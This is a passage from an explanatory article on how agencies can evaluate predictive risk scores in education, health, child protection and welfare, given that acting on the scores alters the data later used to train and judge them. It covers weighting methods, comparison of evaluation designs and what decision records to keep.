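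The result is also weak evidence about pupils far from the cut-off. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so roughly 7,000 get the high-risk label. If the label raised the on-time graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points for all of them, about 340 more would graduate on time. If it did so only for the tenth closest to the cut-off, about 34 more would. The estimate is consistent with both. A meeting with a counsellor might be enough for a pupil who is nearly on track and useless for one who has stopped attending, or it might help the second pupil far more.

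The comparison also does not show what would happen without the system, because pupils on both sides of the cut-off had a score. A trial that Perdomo and colleagues cite came closer to answering that question by randomly assigning 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use an early warning system or not. After a year, the schools that used one had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades.

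Feedback is possible in Wisconsin because the state trains new models every year on the five latest cohorts whose graduation results it knows. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used pupils who were in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14, so schools could have acted on them for three of the five cohorts. If the high-risk label does raise graduation by 4.8 points, pupils just below the cut-off graduated that much more often than they would have with a moderate label, so a model trained on their records would underestimate their risk without the high-risk label. It could then place some similar pupils above the cut-off, and they would lose their priority. Correcting for this would require an estimate of the label's effect, which nobody has for pupils further below the cut-off.

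Wisconsin's accuracy figures are easy to misread. The system's AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 predicted in an early paper, and more pupils graduated than the scores implied. A successful programme would produce both results. But White pupils with scores of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, 45 percentage points more than predicted. An effect of around five points cannot explain that gap, so most of the error must have another cause.

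### Estimating untreated risk from ordinary records

An agency without a trial or a usable cut-off can try to estimate untreated risk from its existing records. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) and *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) favour judging a score by what would happen under a baseline action, such as sending a patient home, rather than by what happened under the action staff chose.

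Acting on a score can change measures of its fairness. Suppose a score flags people in two groups, and without help 40% of those flagged in each group would have an emergency admission. If help reaches only the first group and halves its risk, 20% of the flags there will seem correct, compared with 40% in the second. The score will look biased against the first group, although the score has not changed and that group is better off. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that measures based on the outcomes people would have without help do not change in this way, provided that the population and its response to help stay the same.

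The simplest method of estimation gives more weight to people who went without help when most people like them got it:

estimated untreated risk = (1/n) × sum of Y / (1 − π(x)), over people who got no help

Here n is the total number of people, Y is 1 for someone with a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the share of people with recorded characteristics x who got help. In this invented example, nurses mostly visit patients who live alone.

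| | Patients | Visited | Admissions among the unvisited | Weight of each unvisited patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 100 | 80 | 10 of 20 | 5 |
| Live with others | 100 | 20 | 16 of 80 | 1.25 |

The unvisited patients had 26 admissions, a rate of 26%. This rate underestimates the untreated risk for all 200 patients because it leaves out most of those who live alone. With the weights, the 10 admissions count as 50 and the 16 as 20, for a total of 70 admissions among 200 patients, or 35%. This is the correct untreated risk if nurses chose patients to visit at random within each row.

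Suppose the nurses know who lives alone but the records don't include it. To analysts, the 200 patients look similar and half were visited, so they give every unvisited patient a weight of 2. The estimate is 26% again, nine points too low. Records on two million such patients would give the same wrong answer, and nothing in them would reveal the error. More elaborate methods combine the weights with a model of the outcomes, and give a correct estimate if either one is right. This protects against a badly chosen formula, but the weights and the model use the same records, so neither can adjust for a reason that wasn't recorded.

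The direction of the error depends on why staff chose to help some people and not others. The estimate is too low if nurses visit the frailest patients and leave healthier ones unvisited, but too high if caseworkers skip families they consider beyond help. An analyst who doesn't know the reasons cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

The formula would divide by zero under a strict cut-off, because everyone above it would get help. If nurses visited 99 of the 100 patients who lived alone, the one they didn't visit would represent all 100.

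The method also assumes that helping one person does not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful in Rhode Island, where people can carry naloxone between towns. Mishler and Dalmasso suggest that a score predicting untreated outcomes would not need retraining, but this holds only under their condition that the population does not change. A new medicine would lower the risk for people the agency does not help, and the agency would need new data on them to measure the decrease.

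Agencies can make these assumptions more plausible. Allegheny's supervisors have to write down why they override a default, which records some reasons that would otherwise be missing from the data. An agency could also randomly choose who gets help among people near its cut-off, so that it knows π(x) exactly for them.

### Matching designs to the three questions

Randomising who gets a score, or which staff can see it, is the most reliable way to find out whether the score changes outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising groups of caregivers, because other changes can affect a before-and-after comparison. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the standard to aim for, but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. This objection is weaker when the software can hide scores for some households, as it did in Colorado.

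A trial that randomises access to a score measures the effect of making the score available, whether or not staff use it. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programmes. The caseworkers mostly disregarded the tool, so the pilot cannot show whether its recommendations were good, but it suggests that the tool caused little feedback in the data.

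Even a perfect trial may leave the second question open, because less harm and fuller recording can cancel each other out in an agency's own records, as may have happened in the VHA's opioid trial. To separate these effects, evaluators need a measure that the programme's staff do not influence. The Colorado researchers used hospital records, and the VHA's evaluators had data on deaths. In Camden, the hospitals' discharge data covered 98% of city residents' hospital stays in the state, so the programme probably had little effect on whether an admission was recorded.

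The third question is the most demanding because analysts have to fit a separate model to each group, as described for the two child-protection trials. Both groups need enough outcomes and must be followed for the model's full prediction period. Most of the Welsh trial's comparison group was not followed for that long.

In the table, "with outside data" means that the design needs a measure that the programme's staff do not influence.

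| Design | Did outcomes change? | Did recording change? | Would a retrained model differ? | Main failure | Case and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy monitoring | No answer | No answer | No answer | Help, harm and drift can look the same | SPARRA: version 3 still well calibrated in 2016 |
| Before-and-after | Unreliable | Unreliable | No answer | Regression to the mean; drift | Camden: a 38-point fall that also occurred without the programme |
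| Difference-in-differences | Yes, if trends would have matched | With outside data | Rarely | Another change affects only one group | REACH VET: fewer recorded attempts, no clear change in suicides |
| Regression discontinuity | Near the cut-off | Near the cut-off, with outside data | Near the cut-off | Says little about people far away | Wisconsin: graduation up 4.8 points, or possibly not at all |
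| Individual trial | Yes | With outside data | Yes, if large and long enough | Staff apply what they learn from scores to everyone | Northampton: more placements, fewer later reports |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Yes | With outside data | Only for short-term outcomes | The comparison group disappears | PRISM: no large fall in admissions |
| Lasting hold-out set | Yes | With outside data | Yes | Some people go without a useful score | Proposed for health scores; Colorado hid scores for up to 17 months |
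| Random checks | No, unless the checks are also part of a trial | Yes, if equally thorough | Yes, for selective labels | Too few people from small groups | Rotterdam: irregularities in 21%, against half of the training data |

An agency can combine designs so that one measures what another misses. For example, a welfare office could hide the score from staff for a random tenth of claims, and also check a random sample of claims with hidden and visible scores in the same way. Comparing the two groups would show what the score changes, and the checks would show how many errors staff normally miss.

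### The minimum record

None of these designs works well if the agency cannot reconstruct what happened. Vaid and colleagues recommended tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most remedies for feedback rely on that information, as ACP Internist reports. For each decision, an agency should keep at least four things:

- **The score shown.** This means what staff saw on the screen, including a blank if the software hid the score. In Allegheny, a fault made the displayed score differ from the correct one, and researchers could learn from the mistake only because they could compare the two.
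- **The model version.** A score of 40 may mean a different risk after an update. Allegheny's researchers and the ACLU's auditors number the county's versions differently, which makes it hard to tell which model produced which decisions.
- **The action taken.** Staff should log it even when they do nothing, and give their reason if they depart from the usual response. Mumbai's tuberculosis workers seldom logged their visits, and Scotland has no national record of GPs' consultations.
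- **The source of the label.** An outcome might come from a hospital, a caseworker's decision, a neighbour's tip or a random check. Rotterdam mixed the results of random checks with the rest of its training data, and reporters could not separate them afterwards.

Analysts can use these records to calculate how many similar people got help, set aside the outcomes of people without a score, and test whether different sources of labels agree. But the records do not create a comparison group.

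The agency should also keep the log out of the model's inputs and away from investigators. Otherwise an old high score could raise a family's next score or influence a decision about removing a child.
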